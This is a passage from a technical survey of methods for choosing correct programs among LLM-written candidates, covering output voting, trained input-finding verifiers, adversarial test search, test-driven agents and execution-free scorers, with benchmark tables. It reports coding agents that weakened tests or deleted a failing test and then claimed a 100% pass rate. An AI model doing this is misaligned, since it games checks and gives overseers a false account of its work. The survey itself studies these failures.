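Now suppose that three of the five programs return the second-last item of the sorted list and the other two are correct. All five still agree on [3,1,2], so each gets a vote. On [5,5,3] the three wrong programs return 5 and form the largest group, so only they get a vote. Each wrong program now has two votes and each correct program has one. Every further list with a repeated largest value widens this lead.

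Adding the discriminating input [5,5,3] makes the selection worse here. With only [3,1,2], all five programs would have tied, and a random pick would have been correct 40% of the time. With both inputs, the chance of picking a correct program is zero, because the larger group is wrong. An input that separates programs into two groups shows which group is larger, which helps only if that group is correct.

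Drawing more candidates makes a majority vote more likely to pick whichever output the generator produces most often. If 60% of its programs are correct and the rest all return the second-last item, a majority vote on the input [5,5,3] picks a correct program 68% of the time with five candidates and 85% with 25. If only 40% are correct, the vote succeeds 32% of the time with five candidates and 15% with 25, compared with 40% for a single program.

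The assumption also fails for tasks with several acceptable answers. Two correct programs may print different valid answers, and a vote that compares outputs exactly puts them in different groups.

### Random inputs miss the difference

The vote needs inputs on which the candidates disagree. To measure how much the choice of inputs matters, Ma and colleagues drew 64 candidates per problem from Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They compared voting on random inputs with voting on the benchmark's own test inputs, without its expected outputs. The model produced the random inputs by writing eight small programs per problem, each of which generated eight inputs.

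On USACO, a set of 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 benchmark inputs worked much better than 64 random ones. Random inputs also did worse on LiveCodeBench and on OJBench, a harder set of contest problems, and adding more random inputs did not close the gap.

Random inputs can easily miss a difference between two programs. Suppose one program correctly returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, while another sorts the list and returns the second-last item. Their outputs differ only when the largest value is repeated, which happens in about one in 400 random lists of five numbers between 1 and 1,000. Sixty-four such lists have about a 15% chance of including a case that separates the programs, but someone who compares the two programs can immediately write one, such as [5,5,3].

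### Training a model to find the inputs

Ma and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind CodeRM, trained a model to do this. Their Agentic Verifier receives a problem and two candidate programs. Over several turns, it can run Python or C++ code to try an input on both programs, check the input against the problem's limits and revise it. It finishes by writing a program that prints one input. The input succeeds if it obeys the limits and the two candidates return different outputs on it.

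To build the training tasks, the researchers collected contest problems and had Qwen3-30B write solutions. They kept pairs of solutions that differed on at least one known test input, so that every task had an answer. When a problem had no tests, a language model wrote inputs and the researchers ran several reference solutions on them. They kept only inputs on which most of these solutions agreed, which also removed many problems with more than one valid answer.

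Training had two stages. First, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, attempted the tasks, and the researchers discarded every attempt that failed to separate the two programs. They fine-tuned a 30B model on the roughly 60,000 successful attempts that remained. They then applied reinforcement learning for 400 steps on 10,000 difficult tasks, many of them pairs that only a few inputs could separate. The reward was

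- −1 if the input broke the problem's rules or the verifier produced none,
- 0 if the two programs returned the same output, and
- 1 if they returned different outputs.

The reward does not depend on which program is correct, so there is no trade-off between predicting outputs accurately and exposing bugs. That trade-off limited the small test-writing models. During reinforcement learning, the share of inputs on which the programs' outputs differed rose on held-out tasks, and the share of invalid inputs fell.

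### What the trained verifier adds

To select a program, the system repeatedly picks a random pair of candidates and prompts the verifier for an input on which their outputs differ. It collects 512 inputs this way, runs every candidate on all of them and counts the votes. The table gives Pass@1 with 64 candidates per problem. ICPC-Eval contains problems from university contests, and the researchers assembled the CodeForces set from eight recent contests.

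| Generator and selection method | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, random candidate | 62.8% | 66.2% | 28.9% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| 30B, CodeT | 69.8% | 70.5% | 32.1% | 21.3% | 40.1% |
| 30B, CodeRM | 68.4% | 71.4% | 31.3% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| 30B, vote on random inputs | 70.2% | 70.4% | 34.1% | 22.2% | 40.1% |
| 30B, Agentic Verifier | 74.5% | 73.7% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 46.4% |
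| 235B, random candidate | 75.4% | 74.7% | 37.1% | 23.6% | 39.7% |
| 235B, CodeT | 80.4% | 79.2% | 40.6% | 27.4% | 46.9% |
| 235B, CodeRM | 77.5% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 27.1% | 45.1% |
| 235B, vote on random inputs | 82.2% | 78.9% | 44.2% | 29.7% | 45.4% |
| 235B, Agentic Verifier | 84.1% | 82.9% | 48.6% | 31.2% | 50.9% |

The trained verifier came first in all ten comparisons, but most of the average gain came from voting. Voting on random inputs scored an average of 5.9 points higher than picking a program at random, and the verifier added another 3.6. Some of the verifier's leads over random inputs were only a few problems, such as about two of 232 on OJBench (0.8 points) and three or four of 64 on CodeForces (5.5 points).

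The CodeT and CodeRM rows apply those selection methods to tests written by the general Qwen3-30B model, not by a specialist such as CodeRM-8B, so the table does not compare the verifier with a model trained to write tests. All the methods that run code had the same budget of 512 inputs or tests per problem, but they used different amounts of computation because the verifier holds a separate multi-turn session for each input.

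Several baselines stopped improving as the pool grew from 8 to 64 candidates. The CodeRM baseline got worse in six of the ten comparisons, falling from 21.3% to 18.5% on ICPC-Eval with the 30B generator, and CodeT and the vote on random inputs each got worse in three. The verifier improved in all ten, usually by one to three points. Part of the difference is probably because a larger pool contains more wrong programs that ordinary inputs fail to separate from the correct ones.

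Training mattered more than the size of the model. The next comparison used programs from the 235B generator and 64 inputs per problem.

| Source of the inputs | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No vote, random candidate | 74.7% | 37.1% |
| Untrained 30B model | 78.8% | 43.3% |
| Untrained 235B model | 79.5% | 43.2% |
| Trained 30B verifier | 82.4% | 47.3% |

Without training, the two models did about as well with 64 inputs as random generation did with 512, so the ability to run code was not enough by itself. The trained verifier reached most of its final accuracy with the first 64 inputs. However, it learned on programs written by Qwen3-30B, with Qwen3-235B as its teacher, and those two models were also the only generators in the experiments, so it is unknown how well the verifier tells apart programs written by an unrelated model.

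Ma and colleagues also report that the verifier's advantage grows with difficulty. The table shows its gain over a random candidate on OJBench, in percentage points.

| Selection method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B generator, CodeRM | +5.7 | +6.3 | +7.3 |
| 30B generator, random inputs | +6.0 | +30.0 | +4.6 |
| 30B generator, Agentic Verifier | +6.5 | +27.3 | +13.4 |
| 235B generator, CodeRM | −5.3 | +4.8 | +15.7 |
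| 235B generator, random inputs | +7.3 | +23.3 | +14.8 |
| 235B generator, Agentic Verifier | +7.8 | +31.7 | +34.1 |

These gains come from subtracting the accuracies in the paper, because two of its printed gains for the 30B generator are wrong. These are +4.6 for the verifier on easy problems and +6.0 for random inputs on hard ones. The paper's text also puts the verifier ahead of random inputs on medium problems with both generators, but random inputs score higher with the 30B generator, 82.7% to 80.0%.

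Another inconsistency is harder to resolve. With the 30B generator and 64 candidates, the verifier's overall gain on OJBench was 6.0 points, less than its gain in any of the three difficulty groups. An average cannot be lower than all of its parts, so the overall and by-difficulty tables must cover different problems or conditions. The verifier's large lead on hard problems is plausible, because random inputs are least likely to reach rare cases there, but its size is uncertain.

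### Asking a model which output is right

Voting fails when the correct programs are in the minority. *S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a model's judgement. It first groups the candidates by their outputs on model-written inputs. For each pair of groups, it takes one program from each, and a language model writes inputs meant to make their outputs differ. The system runs both programs on these inputs and shows the model the real outputs, and the model chooses the better program. The submission comes from the group that wins the most comparisons.

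In the example with three wrong programs and two correct ones, S\* compares the two groups once, regardless of their sizes. The model receives both outputs for [5,5,3], which are 5 and 3. Choosing between two answers is easier than predicting one from scratch. A model that takes the word "distinct" into account will pick 3, the minority answer, but one that ignores it will pick 5, so the test-oracle problem remains in a milder form.

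On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 47.4% with one attempt, 55.9% with an agreement vote over 16 candidates, and 70.1% with S\*. But S\* also lets the generator debug each candidate against the public tests for two rounds, and debugging a single program this way reached 59.5%. Li and colleagues isolated the selection step in a separate experiment with eight candidates per problem, in which every method first discarded programs that failed the public tests.

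| How the search chose among the remaining programs | Average Pass@1, four generators |
|---|---|
| At random | 53.8% |
| Most generated tests passed | 55.3% |
| A model compared the programs by reading them | 55.7% |
| S\* | 57.5% |

The results for the four test generators average 55.3%, so generated tests helped a little, and S\* leads them by about two points. The paper instead reports 53.1% for generated tests, which would make the lead about four points, and concludes that they did not help.

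*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* also uses model judgements, in this case to rank groups of programs. In each match, a language model compares one program from each of two groups and picks the better one. Each group plays only some of the others, which keeps the number of matches manageable when there are thousands of candidates. The system randomises the order of the two programs in each match because models can favour an answer for its position in the prompt.

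### Finding inputs without a language model

Ordinary software tools can also look for the inputs. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, use symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknown symbols in place of actual values. At each branch it records the condition that an input must meet to go that way. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, then searches for an input x such that

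x obeys the task's limits, x follows the path in question, and the two programs behave differently on x

If the solver finds an input on which two programs give different outputs, the programs belong in different groups. If it finds none before the time limit, the method treats them as equivalent, so programs that differ only on rare inputs can end up in the same group. To save time, the method compares each new program with one representative of each existing group, starting with the largest group. At the end, it submits the representative of the largest group.

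One LiveCodeBench task asks for the largest product of any non-empty selection of numbers from a list. Ten candidate programs passed the public tests. The solver found the input [0,0,−1], on which one program returned 0 and another returned 1. Further comparisons split the ten programs into four groups, and the largest group contained seven programs, all correct.

The method raised average accuracy across seven generators, with ten candidates each, from 75.4% for a random pick to 82.6% on HumanEval+, and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench. CodeT averaged 79.3% and 61.1%. The method's lead over CodeT depends on first discarding candidates that fail the examples in the task description. Without that filter, its accuracy dropped by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, leaving it slightly below CodeT on both.

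The filter helps because it breaks up wrong majorities. When Cho and colleagues removed it, cases where the largest group was mostly wrong rose from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench. With the filter, 5.6% of 8,969 cases had either a mostly wrong largest group or a wrong representative of a group that contained a correct program. The count includes only cases with at least two correct candidates, so it leaves out the tasks where a wrong majority is most likely. The filter would not help in the second-largest-value example, because the program that returns the second-last item passes the public test.

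More accurate comparisons did not change final accuracy much. On LiveCodeBench, telling the solver the limits on valid inputs raised the share of pairs it judged correctly from 72.1% to 86.6%, but final accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 64.7%.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiffCodeGen, which finds test inputs by fuzzing one candidate program for a minute. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of its code. DiffCodeGen then runs all the candidates on the inputs it kept and measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. It splits the candidates into two clusters by distance and submits the most central program of the larger one.

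DiffCodeGen's main advantage is speed. On LiveCodeBench, it took 22 minutes to generate 18 candidates per problem with GPT-4o mini and select among them, while SkyCoder, a version of S\* without public tests, took 9.9 hours. DiffCodeGen also beat a majority vote based on model-written tests for six of seven generators, losing only with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, 47.9% to 50.8%. Its largest lead was with the 32B model, 54.0% to 45.5%. However, Li and colleagues got 55.9% from their agreement vote with the same model on the same benchmark, so that lead may come from a weak baseline.

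Extra candidates brought diminishing returns. With GPT-4.1 nano, accuracy was 47.4% with one candidate, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18.

Fuzzing a single candidate can also miss inputs that distinguish it from a correct program. The input [3,1,2] already executes all of the second-last-item program, so a fuzzer working on that program would not keep [5,5,3], even though a correct program would give a different output for that input.

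## Can the search look for tests while it looks for programs?

The methods that compare outputs start only after the generator has written all its candidates. By then the search has used up its budget, so new inputs can only help it choose among existing programs. AdverMCTS, which Li and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, looks for inputs during the program search, so each new test can also affect which programs the search writes next.

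### Two searches that feed each other

AdverMCTS runs two tree searches with one language model. The solver searches for programs in the usual way, with one reasoning step per node. The attacker searches for test inputs, and each of its nodes holds a testing strategy written in words, such as "check the boundary condition" or "try large prime numbers".

1. The solver writes a program. If the program passes every public test and every test the attacker has contributed so far, it enters a shared pool.
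2. Once the pool holds at least two programs, the attacker picks a strategy, and the model writes several inputs that follow it. The prompt includes the code of the programs in the pool.
3. The system runs the pool on each input and keeps the input with the highest divergence reward.
4. If the programs disagree on that input, the same language model acts as an arbiter. It reads the task, the input and the conflicting outputs, then either picks the correct output or discards the input as ambiguous or invalid.
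5. The input and the chosen output become a permanent test. Each program that fails it loses 0.1 of its reward, and the loss travels back up the solver's tree.

The divergence reward of an input T is

R(T) = 1[ at least two programs in the pool return different outputs on T ] × w

The bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weight w normalises the reward by the number of different outputs, though the paper gives no formula for w. The search passes the reward back up the attacker's tree, which persists between rounds, so strategies that have produced disagreement get more visits.

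When the budget runs out, the system collects every program the solver wrote, including those that never entered the pool. It ranks them by the share of public tests they pass and breaks ties by the share of the attacker's tests they pass.

Suppose the pool for the second-largest-value task holds one correct program and one second-last-item program. The attacker tries the strategy "repeat the largest value", and the model writes [5,5,3]. The programs return 3 and 5, so the input earns a reward. If the arbiter accounts for the word "distinct", it picks 3 as the correct output. From then on, no second-last-item program can enter the pool, and the correct program wins the final tie.

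The penalty contributes little to this. In the earlier example with two branches, lowering the wrong branch's reward from 1 to 0.9 brings the search back to the right branch after nine visits instead of ten. When Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each program's score instead of using the final tie-break, Pass@1 fell from 49.7% to 46.0% on APPS and from 37.3% to 32.7% on TACO.

### What the attacker adds

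The experiments used 100 problems from each of three difficulty levels in APPS and in TACO, with at most five public tests per problem. Each search wrote 16 programs, one per rollout, and the attacker had two rollouts of its own per round. The table gives Pass@1.

| Method | APPS, Qwen3-4B | TACO, Qwen3-4B | APPS, Qwen3-8B | TACO, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 25.7% | 21.0% | 15.0% | 11.7% |
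| Best of 16 | 36.3% | 24.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |
| PG-TD | 42.0% | 35.0% | 24.3% | 23.3% |
| Same tree search, no attacker | 43.4% | 31.0% | 31.3% | 21.7% |
| RethinkMCTS | 43.7% | 33.7% | 31.7% | 25.3% |
| AdverMCTS | 49.7% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 28.0% |

With the 4B model, the attacker raised the number of solved APPS problems from 130 to 149 out of 300. On each benchmark, the gain was about half of what the same search gained from using all the hidden tests. On TACO, AdverMCTS solved only nine more problems than PG-TD, the strongest other method with the 4B model.

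The attacker improved nearly correct programs more than it improved average quality. On APPS, the submitted programs' average pass rate on the hidden tests rose by 3.4 points, from 69.3% to 72.8%, while the share that passed every hidden test rose by 6.2 points.

Li and colleagues also ran AdverMCTS with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model with 671 billion parameters. AdverMCTS reached 73.3% on APPS and 50.0% on TACO. They report that it also beat best-of-16 and the search without an attacker with this model, but their chart shows exact scores only for AdverMCTS.

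In their conference slides, Li and colleagues put the lead over the search without an attacker at 11.0 points on APPS and 4.0 on TACO. But in the paper's table, 11.0 is the lead over LATS, and 4.0 is the lead over Tree of Thoughts, a search that writes plans and then several programs for each plan.

Rollout counts don't include the attacker's own calls to the model, so comparing token use is more informative. With 16 rollouts, AdverMCTS was more accurate and used fewer tokens than the search without an attacker did with 32.

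### Which parts matter

The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time, using the 4B model. One percentage point equals three problems.

| Version | APPS | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49.7% | 38.0% |
| No test filter at the entrance to the pool | 48.3% | 35.3% |
| Attacker writes one input instead of choosing among several | 46.0% | 33.7% |
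| Attacker cannot read the programs in the pool | 46.0% | 34.7% |
| Attacker samples strategies without a tree | 45.7% | 34.0% |
| Attacker's tree picks branches at random | 43.7% | 32.3% |
| Majority vote replaces the arbiter | 43.7% | 32.7% |
| No attacker | 43.3% | 31.0% |

Removing the entrance filter lowered scores the least, since the tests still decided the final ranking. Letting the attacker read the programs raised scores by about three and a half points on each benchmark. In earlier experiments, models predicted a test's expected output less accurately when the prompt contained a faulty program. AdverMCTS avoids this problem by asking the attacker only for test inputs.

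Giving the attacker more rollouts helped only up to a point. On the APPS competition problems, Pass@1 rose from 31% with one attacker rollout per round to 36% with two. With three or four, accuracy levelled off or fell on both benchmarks. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer search starts to produce borderline-valid inputs, which also make programs disagree. They don't report how many tests were valid at the larger budgets, so this remains a guess, but the reward does have that weakness. For example, the list [4] has no second-largest value. One program might crash on it and another return 4, which earns the attacker a reward although neither program is at fault. Ma and colleagues subtracted a point for invalid inputs when they trained their verifier, while AdverMCTS relies only on the arbiter to guard against them.

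### How much does the filter clean up?

The researchers evaluated the attacker by running its tests on the sample of 565 programs described earlier, all of which had passed the public tests.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-correct programs | 165 | 126 |
| Correct programs | 44 | 230 |

The filter raised the share of correct programs from 48.5% to 64.6%, so more than a third of the programs that passed it were still wrong.

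In the notation of the success formula, the filter accepts a correct program with probability τ = 0.84 and a pseudo-correct one with probability f = 0.43. It therefore multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 0.84/0.43, or about 1.9. Raising the probability of correctness above 90% would take four such filters in a row, which together would reject half of the correct programs. This assumes that the filters err independently, which is unlikely when one model writes all the tests.

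Li and colleagues instead emphasise that 78.95% of the removed programs (165 of 209) were wrong, and conclude that disagreement between outputs is a reliable proxy for correctness. But that percentage describes only the programs the filter removed, and removing programs from this sample at random would have given 51.5%. The 64.6% is closer to what a user cares about, but it doesn't predict Pass@1, because it pools programs from many problems and the search submits the top-ranked program instead of a random survivor.

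### When the arbiter picks the wrong output

The obvious alternative to the arbiter is a majority vote among the programs in the pool. The researchers ran a reference solution on the TACO tests each method labelled.

| Who decides the expected output | Valid tests, TACO | Pass@1, APPS | Pass@1, TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the pool | 37.88% | 43.67% | 32.67% |
| Arbiter | 79.88% | 49.67% | 37.33% |

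The vote chose the correct output less than half the time. With its labels, the search with an attacker solved only one more APPS problem than the search without one. Agreement voting worked much better in Ma and colleagues' experiments, but there it counted agreement on hundreds of inputs across up to 64 candidates, and no single input could eliminate a program. Here at most 16 programs vote on one input, which the attacker chose because the programs disagree about it. Part of the arbiter's advantage may also come from being able to discard an input, since the vote has to label every one.

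The arbiter's TACO score is 37.33% here but 38.00% in the main results. The difference comes from the hard problems, where the number solved is 20 in one table and 22 in another.

A fifth of the arbiter's tests are still wrong, and a program must pass every test to enter the pool. Suppose the arbiter overlooks "distinct" and labels [5,5,3] with 5. Every correct program the solver writes afterwards fails this test and stays out, while programs that return the second-last item get in. Soon these programs fill almost the whole pool. The pool's programs then agree on every input, so the attacker earns no reward and nothing in the search can expose the mistake.

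The chance of including a wrong test grows with the number of tests. If each test is independently valid with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one is wrong is 20% with one test, 36% with two and 67% with five. A wrong test does less harm in the final ranking, which uses the share of tests passed and considers programs that never entered the pool. But it takes several valid tests to offset a wrong one, and the searches found few. In a sample of 100 problems from each of the hardest groups, the average number of valid tests after 16 rollouts was no more than about two on APPS and about 0.4 on TACO. Most of the hard TACO problems therefore had no valid adversarial test. When a problem has only one test and its label is wrong, every correct program ranks below the wrong programs that pass it.

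The divergence reward also misses errors that every program in the pool shares, and no arbiter can fix this. If all the programs return 5 on [5,5,3], the reward is 0 and the arbiter never receives the case. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the reward still suits its purpose, which is to separate pseudo-correct programs from correct ones in the pool. That requires the pool to already contain a correct program, and on hard problems it often doesn't.

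### Treating tests as evidence instead of a gate

One response to bad tests is to let them lower confidence in a program without eliminating the program. *BACE*, by Silva and Perera (2026), keeps a population of programs and a population of tests, and assigns each program and test a probability of being correct. *CoCoEvo* (2025) had already alternated between evolving programs and evolving tests, scoring each population by its results against the other. Silva and Perera add a model of how often test results mislead.

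Let b be the current probability that a test is valid. Let α be the chance that a correct program passes an invalid test, β the chance that a wrong program passes a valid test, and γ the chance that a wrong program passes an invalid one. When a program fails the test, BACE multiplies the odds that the program is correct by

(1 − α)(1 − b) / ( (1 − β)b + (1 − γ)(1 − b) )

and when the program passes, by

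(b + α(1 − b)) / ( βb + γ(1 − b) )

A learning rate dampens both updates, and matching formulas update the tests from the programs' results.

With illustrative values of α = 0.1 and β = γ = 0.3, and ignoring the learning rate, failing a test with b = 0.8 multiplies a program's odds of being correct by 0.26, so a program at 50% drops to 20%. Passing two other tests with the same b raises it to 66%. Failing a test with b = 0.2, the value BACE gives every new test, barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 1.03. Failing a test with b = 1 multiplies them by zero. BACE gives b = 1 only to the one to three examples in the task description, which it calls anchors and never revises. The anchors keep the programs and tests from drifting together towards a shared mistake, but only for behaviour the examples cover. The second-last-item program passes [3,1,2], so it would not be eliminated.

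Silva and Perera compared BACE with CodeSIM, a system that avoids generated tests, on recent LiveCodeBench problems. Averaged over three runs, BACE led by 2.5 points with GPT-5 mini, 5.0 with the open model GPT-OSS-120b and 5.4 with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. AgentCoder, which repairs programs until they satisfy generated tests, did worse with GPT-OSS-120b than asking the model directly for a program.

### One agent that revises both

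AdverMCTS never changes a test once the arbiter has approved it, so any errors in that test remain. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a single agent correct both its tests and its program. The name refers to test-driven development, the practice of writing tests before code. The agent's task is to fill in one missing function in a repository, a complete software project. It reads the surrounding code, writes tests, writes the function and runs the tests. If they fail, the agent is prompted to consider whether the program or the tests are at fault, and it may change either. If they pass, it is prompted to consider whether the tests are thorough enough. The loop ends after ten rounds or when the agent decides to stop.

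The researchers used 455 functions from eight Python projects in the RepoEval benchmark. A function counted as correct if it passed its project's own tests, which the agent never saw.

| System | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, a general coding agent | 61.3% | 84.2% | 53.0% |
| Writes the function once, no tests | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Rereads and revises the function, no tests | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
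| Writes tests, then the function, no revision | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Writes tests, then revises only the function | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| TDD-Agent, revises both | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

With GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, an agent that reread its own code without any tests did better than one that revised its code against tests it couldn't change. Letting the agent change the tests added 8 points for GPT-5 mini, 11 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2 for Qwen3-Coder. The lead over mini-SWE-agent is weaker evidence for the method. With GPT-5 mini, which ran at its minimal reasoning setting, even the version without tests beat mini-SWE-agent by 7 points, so the tools and prompts must account for some of the difference.

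Yu and colleagues also tested writing tests first without running them, on 224 LiveCodeBench problems. Asking for three to five worked test cases before the program raised Pass@1 by 1.7 points for GPT-5 mini, 0.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.0 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with the same prompt without that step. Most of the benefit on RepoEval therefore came from running the tests and revising.

### Do the tests drift towards the code?

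An agent that may edit both the program and its tests can easily make a failing test pass without fixing the program. Suppose it writes a correct test, which expects 3 on [5,5,3], and then a function that returns 5. It can make the test pass by fixing the function, or by deciding that the test was wrong and changing the 3 to a 5.

Yu and colleagues did not measure this drift directly, which would require following each test through the rounds and counting the edits that made a valid test invalid. They report the average quality of the tests in each round, which improved. More suites passed on the reference implementation, and line coverage and mutation score rose. The rise in mutation score is not evidence independent of the pass rate, because they set the score to zero for any suite that failed on the reference. Some suites could also have got worse while the average improved.

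Their closest measure is the share of failed tasks in which the agent changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test or dropped a valid test to fit wrong code. It was 3.03% for GPT-5 mini, 4.76% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8.10% for Qwen3-Coder, which works out to 3 of 99 failures, 2 of 42 and 15 of 185. The paper does not describe how it measured these rates.

In most failures, however, the function passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's tests. In some of these cases the agent's tests were valid but too weak, and in others they contained wrong expected outputs. The published breakdown doesn't show whether those outputs were wrong from the start or became wrong during revision.

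Other experiments suggest that tests catch more faults when models write them before the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for short Python tasks and kept one faulty program per task, choosing faults that most of the reference tests missed. Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%, and step-by-step reasoning did not help. TDD-Agent writes its initial tests from the task description alone, but its own code is in the conversation whenever it revises them.

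*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) documents this drift toward weaker tests. Agents that were repairing failing tests replaced a check that a value equals 5 with a condition that almost anything would satisfy. In another case, an agent failed several times to repair one test, deleted it, and reported a 100% pass rate on the rest.

Even without such an edit, tests can preserve a fault if the test writer assumes that the code is right. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) injected 60,780 faults into 145 proposed changes to software projects and had models write tests for the faulty versions. The generated suites enforced 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, meaning that the faulty code passed a test that a corrected version would fail. They enforced faults more often than they revealed them.

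## Can a trained model judge a program without running it?

Generated tests and output comparison both require running every candidate. An execution-free verifier reads only the task and the program, so at selection time it needs neither test inputs nor an isolated machine for running untrusted code.

A verifier that doesn't run a program has to predict the program's output as well as judge whether that output is correct. For example, running the second-last-item program on [5,5,3] shows that it returns 5, so a verifier given that result only has to judge whether 5 is correct.

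Inala, Wang and colleagues published an early version of the idea, *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers*, in 2022. Ma and colleagues, who built the Agentic Verifier, describe such rankers as models that predict from a program's text whether it is correct or what sort of error it contains. LEVER, published by Ni, Iyer and colleagues in 2023, is also a learned verifier, but it requires running each program because its model also takes the results as input.

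### Training a scorer

The simplest execution-free verifier outputs one number per program. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, built one in five steps.

1. They took 24,000 programming problems with verified tests from a dataset called DeepCoder.
2. They trained a generator, Qwen3-8B, on these problems with reinforcement learning and kept the programs it wrote along the way. The generator improved as it trained, so the collection ranges from poor programs to correct ones.
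3. They labelled a program correct if it passed every test and wrong if it failed any.
4. They paired correct programs with wrong ones for the same problem. As extra wrong examples, they added programs written for a different problem.
5. They trained a model to give the correct program in each pair the higher score.

Let r⁺ be the score of the correct program in a pair and r⁻ the score of the wrong one. The model's implied probability that the first is better is

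σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and training minimises the average of −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻). If the scorer gives 2 to the correct second-largest-value program and 1 to the second-last-item program, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it gives them the opposite scores, the loss is 1.31.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same task. Adding 10 to every score on one task would leave the loss unchanged, so training doesn't give a score of 2 a fixed meaning. The scorer can rank the candidates for a task, but its scores don't show whether all of them are wrong unless someone calibrates a threshold on tasks with known answers.

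Scoring a candidate program takes one pass through the model. Zhu and colleagues report that selecting with CodeScaler was about as accurate as selecting with generated tests and ten times faster. Scorers can also be small. The smallest model in the *Themis* (2026) family, which covers several programming languages, has 0.6 billion parameters. However, a scorer also assigns scores to code that does not parse. Zhu and colleagues worried that plausible-looking broken code could score unpredictably high, so when they used the scorer to train generators, they checked the syntax first and gave invalid code a reward of zero.

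### What weak tests teach the scorer

The labels come from tests, so the scorer learns the tests' mistakes. If the tests for the second-largest-value task never repeat the largest value, a program that sorts the list and returns the second-last item passes them all and is labeled "correct". No training pair then ranks the correct program above it. Other pairs rank it above programs that crash, which teaches the scorer that this approach is a sign of good code. If one test wrongly expects 5 on [5,5,3], the correct program fails that test, the pair is reversed, and the scorer learns to prefer the wrong program.

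Weak tests give every program with the same fault the same wrong label, so these mistakes do not cancel out over thousands of pairs the way random labelling mistakes partly would.

Ma and colleagues found two programs that passed a benchmark's whole test suite, although one of them was wrong. The task was to repeatedly remove adjacent pairs of numbers from a list so that the sum of the differences within the pairs was as large as possible. On the input [98,77,2,86,25,79,96], one program correctly returned 159, but the other returned 167 because it paired numbers that were never adjacent. A scorer trained on that suite's results would treat both programs as correct.

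Cleaner tests produce better scorers. In *ACECODER* (2025), filtering the tests with another model before labelling improved the scorer significantly, especially on the harder benchmarks MBPP+ and BigCodeBench-Hard. The labelling rule matters too. AceCoder's rule counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of the tests, so it would accept a second-last-item program that failed one test in ten. Zhu and colleagues got worse results with this kind of rule.

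### Labels without tests

*CodeRM-NT* (Xia, Zhang and Sun, 2026) collects its training labels without tests. A language model guides a Monte Carlo tree search that writes programs, and a language-model judge reads their execution traces, the step-by-step records of what each program does. The researchers use the judge's verdicts as rewards to train the scorer. The finished scorer reads only the task and the code.

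Judging a program with a trained model instead of tests replaces the tests' errors with the model's, and no trusted test would reveal the mistake if the model misinterpreted the task.

The scorer is mainly meant to supply rewards for training generators, so the published results measure the trained generators rather than candidate selection. Rishubi's model card for *CodeRM-NT* compares five generators, each trained once on rewards from synthetic unit tests and once on the scorer's. The table shows how many percentage points each generator gained or lost when trained with the scorer instead of the tests.

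| Generator | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +1.8 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −0.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | +1.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | +3.1 | +1.8 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
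| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0 | +1.8 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +1.8 | −3.4 | +0.6 |

The card describes the scorer as consistently better than synthetic tests. It was ahead in 19 of the 30 comparisons, behind in eight and level in three, and each generator did worse with the scorer on at least one benchmark. A difference of 1.8 points on HumanEval amounts to three tasks. The card gives no results for the generators before training, so it doesn't show how much either reward helped. The scorer seems to have done about as well as synthetic tests without anyone having to write tests, which is useful but weaker than the card's claim.

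### Verifiers that reason before the verdict

Other execution-free verifiers write out their reasoning before they answer. In *MCTS-Judge* (2025), a language model acts as a code interpreter, tracing the program line by line on a test input and tracking its variables. The system predicts that the program is correct only if every sampled test passes. Even if the model correctly predicts what the second-last-item program returns on [5,5,3], it must also determine that the correct answer is 3.

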